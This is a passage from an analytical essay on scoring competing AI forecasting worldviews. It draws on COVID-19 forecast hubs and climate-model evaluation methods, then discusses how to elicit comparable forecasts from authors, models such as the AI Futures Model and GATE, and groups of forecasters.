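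Becker and colleagues also tested whether using models' past scores to select and weight them improved the combined forecast. Each week they picked the models that had done best over the previous four weeks, and sometimes gave the better ones extra weight. Neither approach consistently beat the unweighted median of all the models. A likely reason is that a model's performance changes as the epidemic does, so the best model last month isn't especially likely to be the best this month. The pool contained no clearly bad models, and a longer record might have helped. They note that an earlier analysis found a benefit from weighting for US deaths, though not for cases. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rank AI worldviews after a few results.

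### Where the forecasts failed

Cases were much harder to forecast than deaths. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level. As cases climbed in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95% intervals. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

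The models usually predicted too few cases when cases were rising and too many when they were falling. The baseline, which always predicts no change, still beat most of them in both phases because its forecasts had wider uncertainty ranges. Deaths are easier to predict than cases because cases rise first. Ordinary health data contain no similar early sign of a rise in cases.

Cramer and colleagues warn against grading models only on turning points, even though those matter most. A model that predicts a dramatic change every week will look very accurate if graders keep only the weeks when one happened. The same applies to someone who expects an intelligence explosion every year. If it comes, that person deserves credit, but graders also have to count the earlier years when it didn't.

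### Wrong scenario or wrong model?

The course of an epidemic several months ahead depends on things that a model of infection can't be expected to predict, such as how many people will accept a vaccine. In December 2020 a group of modellers started the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which collected scenario projections, forecasts of what would happen if stated conditions held.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) assessed the results in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. In nearly every round, the organisers chose two big uncertainties and set two levels for each, making four scenarios. One pair was booster uptake and new variants' ability to escape immunity. Between four and nine teams then ran their models under each scenario, projecting 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

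A projection made this way can miss because the scenario it assumed didn't happen or because the model is wrong. Suppose a model projects 1,000 hospital admissions if 80% of people get vaccinated. If only 60% do and hospitals admit 2,000, the model may still be excellent, since the projection didn't cover 60%. If 80% do get vaccinated and hospitals still admit 2,000, the model is wrong.

To separate the two, Howerton and colleagues scored only what they called plausible scenario-weeks, when a scenario's assumptions were still close to reality. They first removed the 79 of 400 projection weeks that came after an unforeseen variant accounted for half of US infections. They then checked each scenario's assumptions against later data on vaccination and variants, and kept the closest scenario, or two when the data didn't show which was closer. These two steps left 31% of all scenario-weeks.

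New variants disrupted half of the 14 published rounds, after 22 weeks on average. The organisers abandoned another round because Omicron arrived before they could publish it.

In the plausible weeks, the ensemble's error was 46% lower than a no-change forecast's for cases and 58% lower for deaths. It did worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts, but those usually had much more recent data.

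The Delta wave and the first Omicron wave show why the separation is useful. The Delta scenarios were about right on how easily the variant spread, but the ensemble still missed the timing and size of the wave. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people had become less cautious during a summer lull. Without a record of the assumptions, a modeller could have blamed the failure on a wrong estimate of how easily the virus spread. For the first Omicron wave, both the assumptions and the projections were right.

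Howerton and colleagues report a weakness in the method. If they had picked the right scenarios, those scenarios should have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, the ensemble was apparently sometimes right for the wrong reasons. The researchers also chose the plausible scenarios after seeing what had happened, which may have made the projections look more accurate than they were. One remedy they suggest is to rerun the old models with the correct assumptions. This works for software, but people can't genuinely forecast an outcome they already know.

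Teams given the same conditions may still answer different questions. In one round, all the teams assumed the same average length of immunity and the same minimum level of protection. Their results still differed widely, partly because some models were very sensitive to how immunity faded to that minimum.

### Two ways of averaging

The two hubs combined their models differently. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* describes the two basic methods. A linear opinion pool averages the probabilities that the models give to each outcome. The Vincent method averages the models' quantiles, so the ensemble's median is the average of the models' medians.

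Suppose one model assigns nearly all its probability to about 100 deaths and another to about 300. Averaging their quantiles gives a confident forecast of about 200, an outcome to which both models assign almost no probability. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a 50% chance each of about 100 and about 300 deaths.

Quantile averaging makes sense if the models are noisy measurements of the same thing, like several thermometers in one room, because their differences are then mostly error, which averaging helps cancel. If the models are instead different hypotheses, of which perhaps only one is right, it makes sense to average their probabilities. The Forecast Hub took the median of the quantiles, which is similar to quantile averaging. The Scenario Modeling Hub's organisers came to think of its models as different hypotheses, and they averaged probabilities from the fourth round on.

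AI worldviews are more like hypotheses. If one camp expects superintelligence in 2028 and another in 2080, hardly anyone expects it in 2054, the average of the two, and a government that planned for 2054 would be wrong according to both camps.

The Scenario Modeling Hub dropped the highest and lowest probabilities for each possible outcome before averaging the rest. This improved its scores, presumably because it removed some wild estimates. Copying this method would be risky when comparing worldviews. If the probability of a catastrophe is 1% under three worldviews and 40% under a fourth, trimming removes the 40% and gives an average of 1%, compared with about 11% without trimming.

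### Did one family of models do better?

Most of these results concern individual models, but a few researchers have scored families of models. This is the closest equivalent in epidemiology to scoring worldviews.

Rahmandad and colleagues sorted 61 of the Forecast Hub's models by type and compared 490,210 of their forecasts of deaths, some as far as 20 weeks ahead. Statistical models beat ordinary mechanistic ones for the first few weeks but did worse beyond four or five weeks. Mechanistic models whose builders reset them to match the latest data before each forecast did best at both short and long range.

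They suggest that a statistical model can follow a recent trend very closely but has little basis for forecasting once the trend breaks, while a mechanistic model at least includes the reasons epidemics slow down. They call these results associations because better modellers may simply be more likely to reset their models.

To test the idea, they built a very simple mechanistic model that included resetting and assumed that people become more cautious as deaths rise and relax as deaths fall. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the best models in the hub, up to 20 weeks ahead. They also removed features one at a time to see what each contributed, and concluded that the human reaction was the key to long-range accuracy. Scoring helped to find a missing cause here, which is more useful than a ranking. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*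 similarly complains that many mechanistic models overestimated the epidemic's growth, probably because people respond to danger.

The European evidence is less clear. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* covers 181,851 forecasts from 47 models. Raw scores differed between types of model, but the differences mostly disappeared after adjustment for how hard each forecast was. An earlier draft by Sherratt, Grah and colleagues, *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, looked only at deaths and found that mechanistic models ranged from better than the ensemble to three times worse, so a model's type did little to predict how well it would perform.

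The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the European hub's forecasts covered only the next four weeks, while Rahmandad and colleagues found that mechanistic models' advantage lay mostly beyond that. If both are right, a short contest could rank the model families wrongly or fail to separate them, even though one is better at the questions people most want answered.

How well a model does depends on conditions as well as on how far ahead it forecasts. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that models based on growth rates helped most when infections were steadily rising or falling, while flatter forecasts helped when the data were erratic. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* tested 14 models of several types on artificial outbreaks and found that each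 was at some point the best and at some point the worst.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the hubs' procedure would work for AI. People with different worldviews can answer the same questions by the same date, and they can give quantiles for a company's revenue as easily as for deaths. A public archive would stop them from changing old forecasts unnoticed. Comparing worldviews in pairs would make it possible to score worldviews that don't cover every question. Someone who predicts rapid progress as long as spending on chips keeps growing shouldn't lose points for that prediction if spending collapses, provided they recorded the condition beforehand.

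The hubs had a great deal of data. Each model in the deaths contest could be scored on up to 17,006 outcomes in a year and a half. These outcomes were far from independent, since deaths often rose in Ohio and Indiana at the same time, but they still covered several separate waves. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet on the Mathematical Olympiad took more than three years to produce one result.

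Everyone in the hubs had also accepted in advance that the Johns Hopkins counts would decide the scores, although the counts had plenty of faults, including 11 cases in which a place reported a negative number of deaths for a week. The AI camps don't even agree about whether a high benchmark score shows that AI can do a job.

A COVID-19 model is usually software that produces its own numbers, whereas a person has to work out what numbers a worldview implies. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to worry about this difference. A few researchers and volunteers forecast by judgement, and their combined forecast beat an ensemble of models on cases, with 11% less error two weeks ahead, though the models did better on deaths. Good judgement can evidently make up for the lack of a model, so it could also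 make up for a bad worldview.

Repeated testing is the hardest feature of the hubs to reproduce for AI. A modeller who missed the Delta wave could try again with Omicron a few months later, but an AI takeoff would happen at most once. It would also be a turning point, which is where the hubs' forecasts were least reliable. The lack of repeated tests makes AI closer to climate science, where the most important predictions can't be checked for decades.

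## How does climate science judge models whose main prediction lies decades ahead?

Nobody can check a climate model's projection for 2100 until 2100, but a government deciding how high to build a sea wall can't wait that long. Climate scientists therefore judge models indirectly, by comparing each model's simulation of the past with measurements and by checking how earlier models' projections turned out.

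### The same experiments for every model

A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and calculates how heat, air and water move through it. Research groups build their models differently and get different results. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in the mid-1990s with a handful of models, has every group run the same experiments so that scientists can compare the results.

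*Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design* (Eyring, Bony and colleagues, 2016) sets out four standard experiments, plus a simulation of the climate since 1850. In one experiment, modellers hold conditions at their 1850 levels to see whether the model's climate drifts on its own. In another they quadruple carbon dioxide abruptly, and in a third they raise it by 1% a year. In the fourth they feed in observed sea temperatures to test the atmosphere alone. These runs show how each model behaves rather than forecast the climate, and a modelling group must complete them to take part in the project.

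Groups are also supposed to use the same inputs, such as past greenhouse gas levels and volcanic eruptions. If two groups used different estimates of past air pollution and got different temperatures, nobody could tell whether the models or the estimates caused the difference. Eyring and colleagues therefore want the main runs to use common inputs, and separate runs to explore uncertainty about those inputs.

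Shared input data can also introduce the same error into many models. input4MIPs, the project that supplies CMIP's input data, warned modellers in its *2026-02-12 update* (2026) about an artificial jump in its ozone data between the 1850 conditions and the start of the historical run. Comparisons between models could easily miss such an error because every model that used the data would share it.

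The seventh round, CMIP7, is now under way. Its historical runs continue to 2021 instead of 2014, and new compulsory experiments measure how much the same inputs change each model's energy balance (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025, *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*). Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, expected more than 30 modelling centres to contribute.

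CMIP7 results have only begun to arrive. EERIE's seminar *All things CMIP7* (2026), held on 16 November, covered data that groups had submitted or were about to submit. CLIVAR, an international programme of ocean and climate research, plans a three-day event in January 2027 to test the new models against historical trends. Most evidence about how well models perform therefore still comes from CMIP6 and earlier rounds.

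CMIP's projections also depend on scenarios for future emissions, which a separate group designs. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather 2026) reports that the seven new scenarios lead to between 1.6°C and 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C in the previous set. The top of the range fell because renewable energy became cheaper and governments adopted climate policies, so the designers no longer consider the old high-emissions scenario plausible. It did not fall because scientists had lowered their estimates of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, though a reader who saw only the headline temperatures could easily think so.

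### Testing a model on the past

Climate scientists can test a model by running it over a past period and comparing the result with what happened, which is called hindcasting. CMIP now has software that makes many of these comparisons quickly. O'Rourke, one of the project's leaders, says the results will appear alongside each model's output, so anyone who downloads a projection will be able to see how well the model reproduced the past.

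The trouble with hindcasting is that modellers already know the answer. Many clouds are smaller than a grid cell, so models represent them with simplified formulas containing numbers that modellers tune before the main experiments. Science of Doom's *Models on and off the catwalk* (2014) explains that they adjust the clouds to balance the energy entering and leaving the Earth, which doesn't necessarily make the clouds more realistic. Modellers also treat reproducing the warming since the 1800s as a basic requirement, so a match with that record is weak evidence that a model is accurate.

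A failed hindcast is more informative than a successful one, because the modellers already knew the observations they had to match. Dunne and colleagues describe a failure in the tropical Pacific, where the western side has warmed and the eastern side has cooled slightly, while the models on average show the opposite pattern. Observed trends there and in the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of or outside the range that CMIP6 models produce. A model can therefore get the global average right while putting the warming in the wrong places.

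### How the old projections turned out

Modellers have published projections of global temperature since 1970, and they could not have tuned them to temperatures that came later. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues graded 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 against the warming observed after publication. A projection passed if the 95% uncertainty range for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 passed.

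As with the COVID-19 scenario projections, some of the other climate projections may have failed because their assumptions were wrong, in this case about emissions. According to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, some old projections assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, when the true figure was about 414.

To separate the physics from the emissions, Hausfather and colleagues divided each projection's warming by the forcing that it assumed. Forcing is the push that greenhouse gases and other influences give to the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. They then multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

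implied response = 3.7 × (warming / increase in forcing)

The result is roughly how much the planet would warm by the time carbon dioxide had doubled. Here is how it works with invented numbers:

| | Increase in forcing | Warming | Implied response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1.0 | 0.5°C | 1.85°C |
| Projection P | 2.0 | 1.0°C | 1.85°C |
| Projection Q | 0.6 | 0.5°C | 3.08°C |

Projection P was wrong about the temperature by a factor of two, although its physics was right. Projection Q assumed too little forcing and exaggerated the climate's response to it, and these two errors cancelled out to give exactly the right temperature.

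After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections (82%) passed, including five that had failed before. The only one that went from passing to failing was a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell, which had one of the best matches to observed temperatures. It matched well because two mistakes largely cancelled: it ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made it respond too strongly, and it left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

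The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Congress in 1988. The scenario his group called the most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model responded perhaps 21% too strongly, which is within the uncertainty. Critics were right that the projected warming was too high, but a good part of the error came from assumptions about methane and industrial gases.

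The correction can mislead, as it did for another of Hansen's 1988 scenarios, in which forcing stopped rising after 2000. Because the oceans respond slowly, the planet keeps warming for a while after forcing levels off, and dividing warming by forcing then makes the response look too strong. The same model therefore failed under this scenario after passing under the other two. The method works only if the real world was reasonably similar to the assumed one. The organisers of the COVID-19 scenario hub discarded weeks when their assumptions were badly wrong, while Hausfather and colleagues could keep most of their data because they had a formula from physics for adjusting it.

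The rise from 10 to 14 also overstates the improvement. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Because past forcing is uncertain, correcting for it widens the uncertainty ranges, which makes it easier for a projection to pass. For one 1970 projection, the range of possible skill scores widened from 0.57 to 0.99 before the correction to −0.11 to 0.94 after it.

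"No change" is also an easy baseline to beat for projections from the 1990s, because the world was already warming. Extending the recent warming trend would have been a harder test. "No change" was a fairer baseline in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

The 17 projections also amount to fewer than 17 independent tests, since five come from two papers by Hansen's group. Because nearly all of the projections passed, the exercise did little to show which model was best. It mainly supported the physics the models share, which is still valuable because some people had doubted that climate models could predict warming at all.

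Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of temperatures were too few to judge it well. Natural ups and downs can hide the underlying warming over such a short period.

### Why one model shouldn't get one vote

Climate models with different names may have the same faults. As Abramowitz and colleagues point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (2019), modelling groups read the same literature, test their models on the same data and even share sections of code. This overlap weakens the case for the obvious way to combine projections, which is to average them with equal weight for each model. That would be reasonable if each group had built its model from scratch.

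*Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) traced family relationships among climate models by comparing their simulated temperature or rainfall patterns, without using information about who had built them. This grouped together models from the same institution, models with the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model. A second paper called *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) examined the next generation. The new models matched observations better, and the worst of the old ones had disappeared. But most of the new models were strongly tied to their predecessors, so agreement between generations only weakly confirms their results.

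Another way to find related models is to examine their code. Kuma and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced 167 models back to 12 main families. They concentrated on the code for the atmosphere because, according to the science magazine Eos, differences in how models represent clouds probably contribute most to their disagreement about how much the planet will warm.

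Judging models became a practical problem with the "hot models" of CMIP6. Scientists often compare models by their transient climate response, which is the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled in an experiment where it rises by 1% a year. The doubling takes about 70 years. Several CMIP6 models had responses above 2.5°C, considerably higher than most CMIP5 models, and they raised the average when all models were weighted equally.

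Kuma and colleagues found that giving less weight to models related to many others removed part of the difference in expected warming between the two generations of models. Some of the apparent increase therefore came from which families contributed the most models. Several other studies found that the models predicting the most warming fitted past warming poorly, which was a separate reason to trust them less.

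### Weighting by performance and independence

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, combined both reasons in one formula. The weight of model *i* is

*w*ᵢ = exp[−(*D*ᵢ/σ_D)²] / (1 + Σ exp[−(*S*ᵢⱼ/σ_S)²])

where the sum runs over every other model *j*. *D*ᵢ is the model's distance from observations, so the top of the fraction shrinks as its fit gets worse. *S*ᵢⱼ is its distance from model *j*. A model with no close relatives has a denominator near 1, while an exact duplicate adds 1 to the denominator and halves the weight. The two constants set how quickly these effects fade with distance. Brunner and colleagues used 0.43 for σ_D and 0.54 for σ_S.

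Suppose models A and B are near copies that project 5°C of warming, and an unrelated model C projects 3°C. A and B are each 0.6 from observations, and C is 0.4 away. A and B are 0.1 apart, and both are 1.5 from C. The numerator is then about 0.14 each for A and B and 0.42 for C, and the denominator is about 1.97 each for A and B and 1.00 for C. Dividing gives weights of 0.07, 0.07 and 0.42, which the table rescales to add up to 100%.

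| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.3°C |
| Independence only | 25% | 25% | 50% | 4.0°C |
| Independence and performance | 13% | 13% | 74% | 3.5°C |

Brunner and colleagues applied the formula to 33 CMIP6 models. They judged performance on five measures of temperature and air pressure from 1980 to 2014, because a model might match any one of them by accident. The warming trend was the measure most closely related to future warming, but also the one that natural variation affected most. Runs of the same model from slightly different starting conditions can differ in their trends about as much as different models do. They therefore gave the trend half the weight and split the rest among the other four measures.

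Researchers checked the independence part of the weighting by adding a duplicate of MIROC6, a model with no close relatives. MIROC6's weight fell by almost half, as it should, and the other models' weights didn't change. When they duplicated a German model with several relatives, its weight fell by only about 20%, and most of the other models that lost weight shared components with it.

The weighting removed most of the hot models' influence and lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century to 3.7°C above the 1995–2014 level, from 4.1°C when every model counted equally. Both figures assume the very high emissions that CMIP7's designers have since called implausible, so neither is now a good forecast, but the difference between them shows how much the weighting changes a projection.

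Nobody can yet check whether the weighted figure for 2100 is better, so Brunner and colleagues used a perfect model test, in which one model stands in for the real world. They treated an older CMIP5 model's 1980–2014 output as observations and weighted the CMIP6 models by how well they matched it. They then checked whether the weighting brought the CMIP6 projection closer to the older model's simulated future. They did this with 27 older models, each time leaving out the CMIP6 models directly descended from the one being tested.

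The weighting improved projections by a median of about 12% to 22%, depending on the emissions scenario and the period, but made them worse in about 15% of cases. In one case, an older model resembled the cooler CMIP6 models up to 2014, so the weighting lowered the projection, but the older model then warmed more than average. Even with complete data from a simulated world, favouring models that match the past sometimes makes a projection less accurate.

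The test also assumes that the real world behaves like one of the models, so it can't reveal that every model leaves out the same process.

Brunner and colleagues used a similar procedure to decide how strongly to favour the best models, choosing the strongest weighting that still left the pretend real world within the projected 10–90% range in 80% of cases. Weighting models only by their fit to the past could easily have given almost all the weight to a few models and made the projections overconfident. *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, describes a related problem that Herger and colleagues found. Choosing a set of models to match one variable, such as rainfall, made the set worse on other variables and its uncertainty ranges too narrow.

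Scientists also disagree about what similarity between models means. Brunner and colleagues treat it as a sign of copying and give similar models less weight, while others treat agreement as a sign of reliability and give more weight to models near the average. Both can be right, because two groups may get similar results by sharing code or by separately getting the physics right. Comparing outputs alone can't always distinguish these cases, so there is good reason to look at the code as well.

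### Emergent constraints

Across many climate models, a quantity that scientists can measure now is sometimes closely related to one they can't measure for decades. They call such a relationship an emergent constraint because it emerges from comparing models and narrows the range of plausible futures.

*Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* (Liang et al., 2020) reports, for example, that CMIP6 models that warmed faster from 1970 to 2014 also tend to warm more over the rest of this century. Suppose models with past warming of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3°C per decade project 2.0, 3.5 and 5.0°C of future warming. These points lie on a straight line, so if observed warming was 0.18°C per decade, the line gives 3.2°C of future warming, even though no model projected that amount.

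An emergent constraint is close to what people want for AI, a near-term measurement they can use to learn something about the distant outcome they care about. But there are two serious objections to emergent constraints.

Many emergent constraints, which are correlations across models between an observable quantity and future warming, may be due to chance. Models produce thousands of quantities that a researcher can compare with future warming. If 1,000 of them are unrelated to it, about 50 will still pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. The risk is greater because many models share ancestry and so aren't independent. With 33 independent models, a correlation of 0.4 would pass the test. If those 33 are equivalent to only about 12 independent models, the correlation would have to be about 0.58. A convincing constraint therefore needs a physical explanation, preferably one that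 somebody proposed before finding the correlation, and it should hold up in the next generation of models.

The warming trend does have such an explanation. A planet that responds strongly to greenhouse gases should warm faster both now and later.

The other objection is that models may share an error. If every model leaves out or misrepresents the same process, a relationship can hold in all of them and still fail in the real world. The Pacific is a worrying case because sea temperature patterns affect clouds, and clouds affect how much the whole planet warms. The eastern Pacific has cooled slightly, and if that cooling is temporary, it may have slowed past warming in a way that won't last. A constraint based on the past trend would then underestimate future warming, and the problem wouldn't show up in models that don't reproduce the pattern.

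Brunner and colleagues' weighting puts the likely range of the transient climate response at 1.6–2.2°C. They report that two emergent constraint studies found likely ranges of 1.3–2.1°C and 1.2–2.0°C. The agreement is reassuring, but less so than agreement among three independent measurements would be, because all three studies rely partly on the same historical warming trend.

### How well does this carry over to AI?

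Climate models share known physics. They all have to account for the energy that enters and leaves the planet, and they disagree mostly about how processes such as cloud formation change the result. The processes that warmed the planet after 1970 will also be at work in 2070, so a good record on past warming is evidence about future warming, even if it can't determine the exact amount.

AI worldviews have no such common core. "AI 2027" forecasts that automated research will become the main cause of progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow deployment to keep limiting AI's effects. On the first view, the most important process has barely started, so data from before it started are weak evidence of how strong it will be.

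The closest parallel to an AI catastrophe in climate science is probably a tipping point, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, rather than the steady rise in global temperature. Climate models are much less reliable for tipping points. Dunne and colleagues say that CMIP6-era models poorly represent some of the processes behind a collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet. This weakness remains despite decades of success in predicting average temperature, which is a reason for caution about using near-term accuracy to judge predictions of AI catastrophe.

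Hindcasting is even less useful for AI. Climate modellers have temperature records going back to 1850, and many other measurements that they didn't use for tuning. Both AI worldviews took their current form in 2025, when their authors already knew about ChatGPT, rapidly rising benchmark scores and slow adoption in hospitals. Both can explain all of these. Failing to do so would count against a worldview, but explaining events that were already known is only weak evidence for it. Predictions written down before the event are much better evidence, as they were for the climate models of the 1970s.

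The correction for wrong inputs is more promising. If forecasters recorded how much computing power they expected and how much capability they expected it to produce, graders could tell which expectation was wrong. But climate scientists agree that forcing drives warming, and they can measure forcing in watts per square metre. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, don't think that computing power, or even capability, determines AI's effects on society. An adjustment that seems fair to one camp may therefore seem irrelevant to the other.

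The warning about equal votes also applies to AI forecasts. Ten forecasters who have read the same scenario and extrapolated the same benchmark trend provide much less evidence than ten who worked separately. But measuring their independence by comparing their answers, as Brunner and colleagues do with climate models, could be badly misleading. The two AI camps give similar answers to many questions about the next few years for quite different reasons, so the formula might treat them as near copies. Tracing the origins of the forecasters' assumptions, as Kuma and colleagues did with climate model code, would be safer.

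Emergent constraints are the hardest of these methods to apply to AI. CMIP has dozens of models that each produce numbers for both the present and 2100, and scientists still worry that correlations across them arise by chance. AI has only a few developed worldviews, and most don't produce numbers. If only two did, a straight line would fit any pair of quantities perfectly, whether or not they were related.

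## How could AI worldviews be made to answer the same questions?

Most AI worldviews exist as essays, so someone has to work out what probabilities they imply. The probabilities can come from the essay's author, a mathematical model, forecasters who believe the worldview, or outsiders who answer as if they believed it. These methods can give different numbers for the same worldview.

### Asking the authors

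The people who put forward a worldview know best what they meant, and some of them welcome being graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, say they put a lot of effort into filling their scenario with concrete predictions that events could prove wrong.

Authors' forecasts reflect everything they believe, including things that have little to do with their worldview. When AI Futures Project published its forecasting model in December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for AI that can fully automate coding. His own median was mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but mentioned private information that pushed him towards earlier dates. If coding is fully automated in 2032, Lifland will score well partly because he distrusted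 his own model.

Authors also change their forecasts quickly. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Forecasts therefore need a fixed submission deadline and a public archive, as the COVID-19 hubs had.

### Letting a model answer

People who build a quantitative model have to write down their assumptions. The AI Futures Model, for example, covers the core of the "AI 2027" worldview, the loop in which AI improves AI. Its main inputs are the computing power and staff available to the leading AI company, and a measure of coding ability from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. That measure, called a "time horizon", is the length of software task an AI can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people.

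The calculation has three stages. First, AI takes over coding. Then it improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. Finally, it improves itself without human researchers. The program estimates how much AI speeds up research over time and gives a date for each milestone. Since many of the inputs are guesses, it repeats the calculation with different values to produce a range of dates.

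Whether the last stage explodes depends largely on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Suppose only taste is improving, and the speedup from AI takes 12 months to double the first time. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, they keep slowing down, as in the fizzle model. The team's earlier model used about 0.7. The new model's median case uses 1.2, and doublings get faster in only 38% of its simulations, although extra computing power and better coding can still produce a fast takeoff.

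The best-known proponents of an intelligence explosion have built a model in which most runs lack this particular runaway loop, so its overall forecast mixes worldviews. Anyone who wants to score the explosion separately should use only the runs that contain one.

Model builders also revise their models, so organisers need to decide which version to score. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at the AI company Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given an acceleration that large a probability of less than 4%. They then kept only the simulations that matched the estimate and made new forecasts from those. That is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but organisers should treat the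 filtered model as a new entry and still score the original on its forecast of less than 4%.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. In the model, investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If computing power doubles and algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of human tasks, which raises output and helps pay for more investment. Users can change settings such as how much computing power full automation needs and how much the remaining human tasks limit output. The results include world output, consumption, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks automated.

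GATE was meant to connect people with extremely different expectations. Potlogea and Ho contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will raise US output by less than 2% over ten years with the view that the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, the world economy would be almost 14 times as large after ten years.

GATE would be a poor way to get forecasts for Narayanan and Kapoor's worldview, because it leaves out slow adoption. In GATE, enough effective compute automates a task without any wait for hospitals or courts to approve. A user can slow growth by making automation expensive or the remaining human tasks hard to replace, but neither is quite what Narayanan and Kapoor mean. GATE's list of tasks is also fixed, so it can't represent an economy in which new human tasks keep appearing. A slow run would match their worldview's growth rate through a different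 mechanism, so its answers to other questions would probably misrepresent their worldview.

GATE also assumes a benevolent planner who invests to maximise people's long-run consumption. Epoch AI reports that, with the default settings, this planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI says the results are conditional on the model's assumptions and aren't its own forecasts, so scoring the defaults as "Epoch's worldview" would be unfair. Even people who think AI matters enormously may reject the defaults. One reviewer, whose comments Epoch AI published, found them very different from what he considered likely and asked for presets closer to views like his.

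### Grouping forecasters by what they believe

Another method is to ask many people for forecasts, group them by worldview, and compare the groups' averages. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The groups disagreed much more about whether society would be disrupted, for example by world energy use halving or doubling within a year. For each of four such events, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

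These groups were based on people's backgrounds rather than their beliefs. A small group's median also depends heavily on who happened to join and how good they are at forecasting. Organisers could reduce the effect of differences in skill by scoring everyone on unrelated questions and comparing people with similar scores.

To group people by worldview, organisers should ask what they believe about causes, such as whether slow adoption would still limit AI's effects after AI could do nearly every job. If organisers instead grouped people by how soon they expected superintelligence, the grouping itself would guarantee that the groups' forecasts of its arrival differed.

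### Forecasting as if a worldview were true

Tetlock suggested asking how likely events would be if a commentator's view were correct. This lets one forecaster answer for several worldviews. If Ann answers once as a believer in "AI 2027" and once as a believer in normal technology, her skill affects both sets of answers, so the difference between them comes mostly from the worldviews as she understands them.

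A forecaster who answers on behalf of a worldview may misread it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will never be far behind AI at forecasting elections. Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that he missed their point, because their idea of human ability includes tools and training and isn't fixed by biology. Alexander is a careful writer who was responding to their essay at length, so a forecaster working from a two-page summary might well do worse.

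Before the deadline, the authors could read the outsiders' reasons, without seeing the probabilities, and mark any that misrepresent the worldview. Or they could answer a few of the questions themselves. If Narayanan says 10% and outsiders imitating him say 45%, the organisers should fix the summary before using the other answers.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of this method on AI worldviews, with either people or language models. Language models would make it cheap to run the same question hundreds of times with differently worded summaries and see how much the answers changed. But their training data include years of online arguments about these worldviews, with many caricatures, and may also include the answers to questions about the past. A useful first trial would give a language model the essays and ask it for numbers that the authors had recorded but not yet published.

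### Is forecasting itself part of one worldview?

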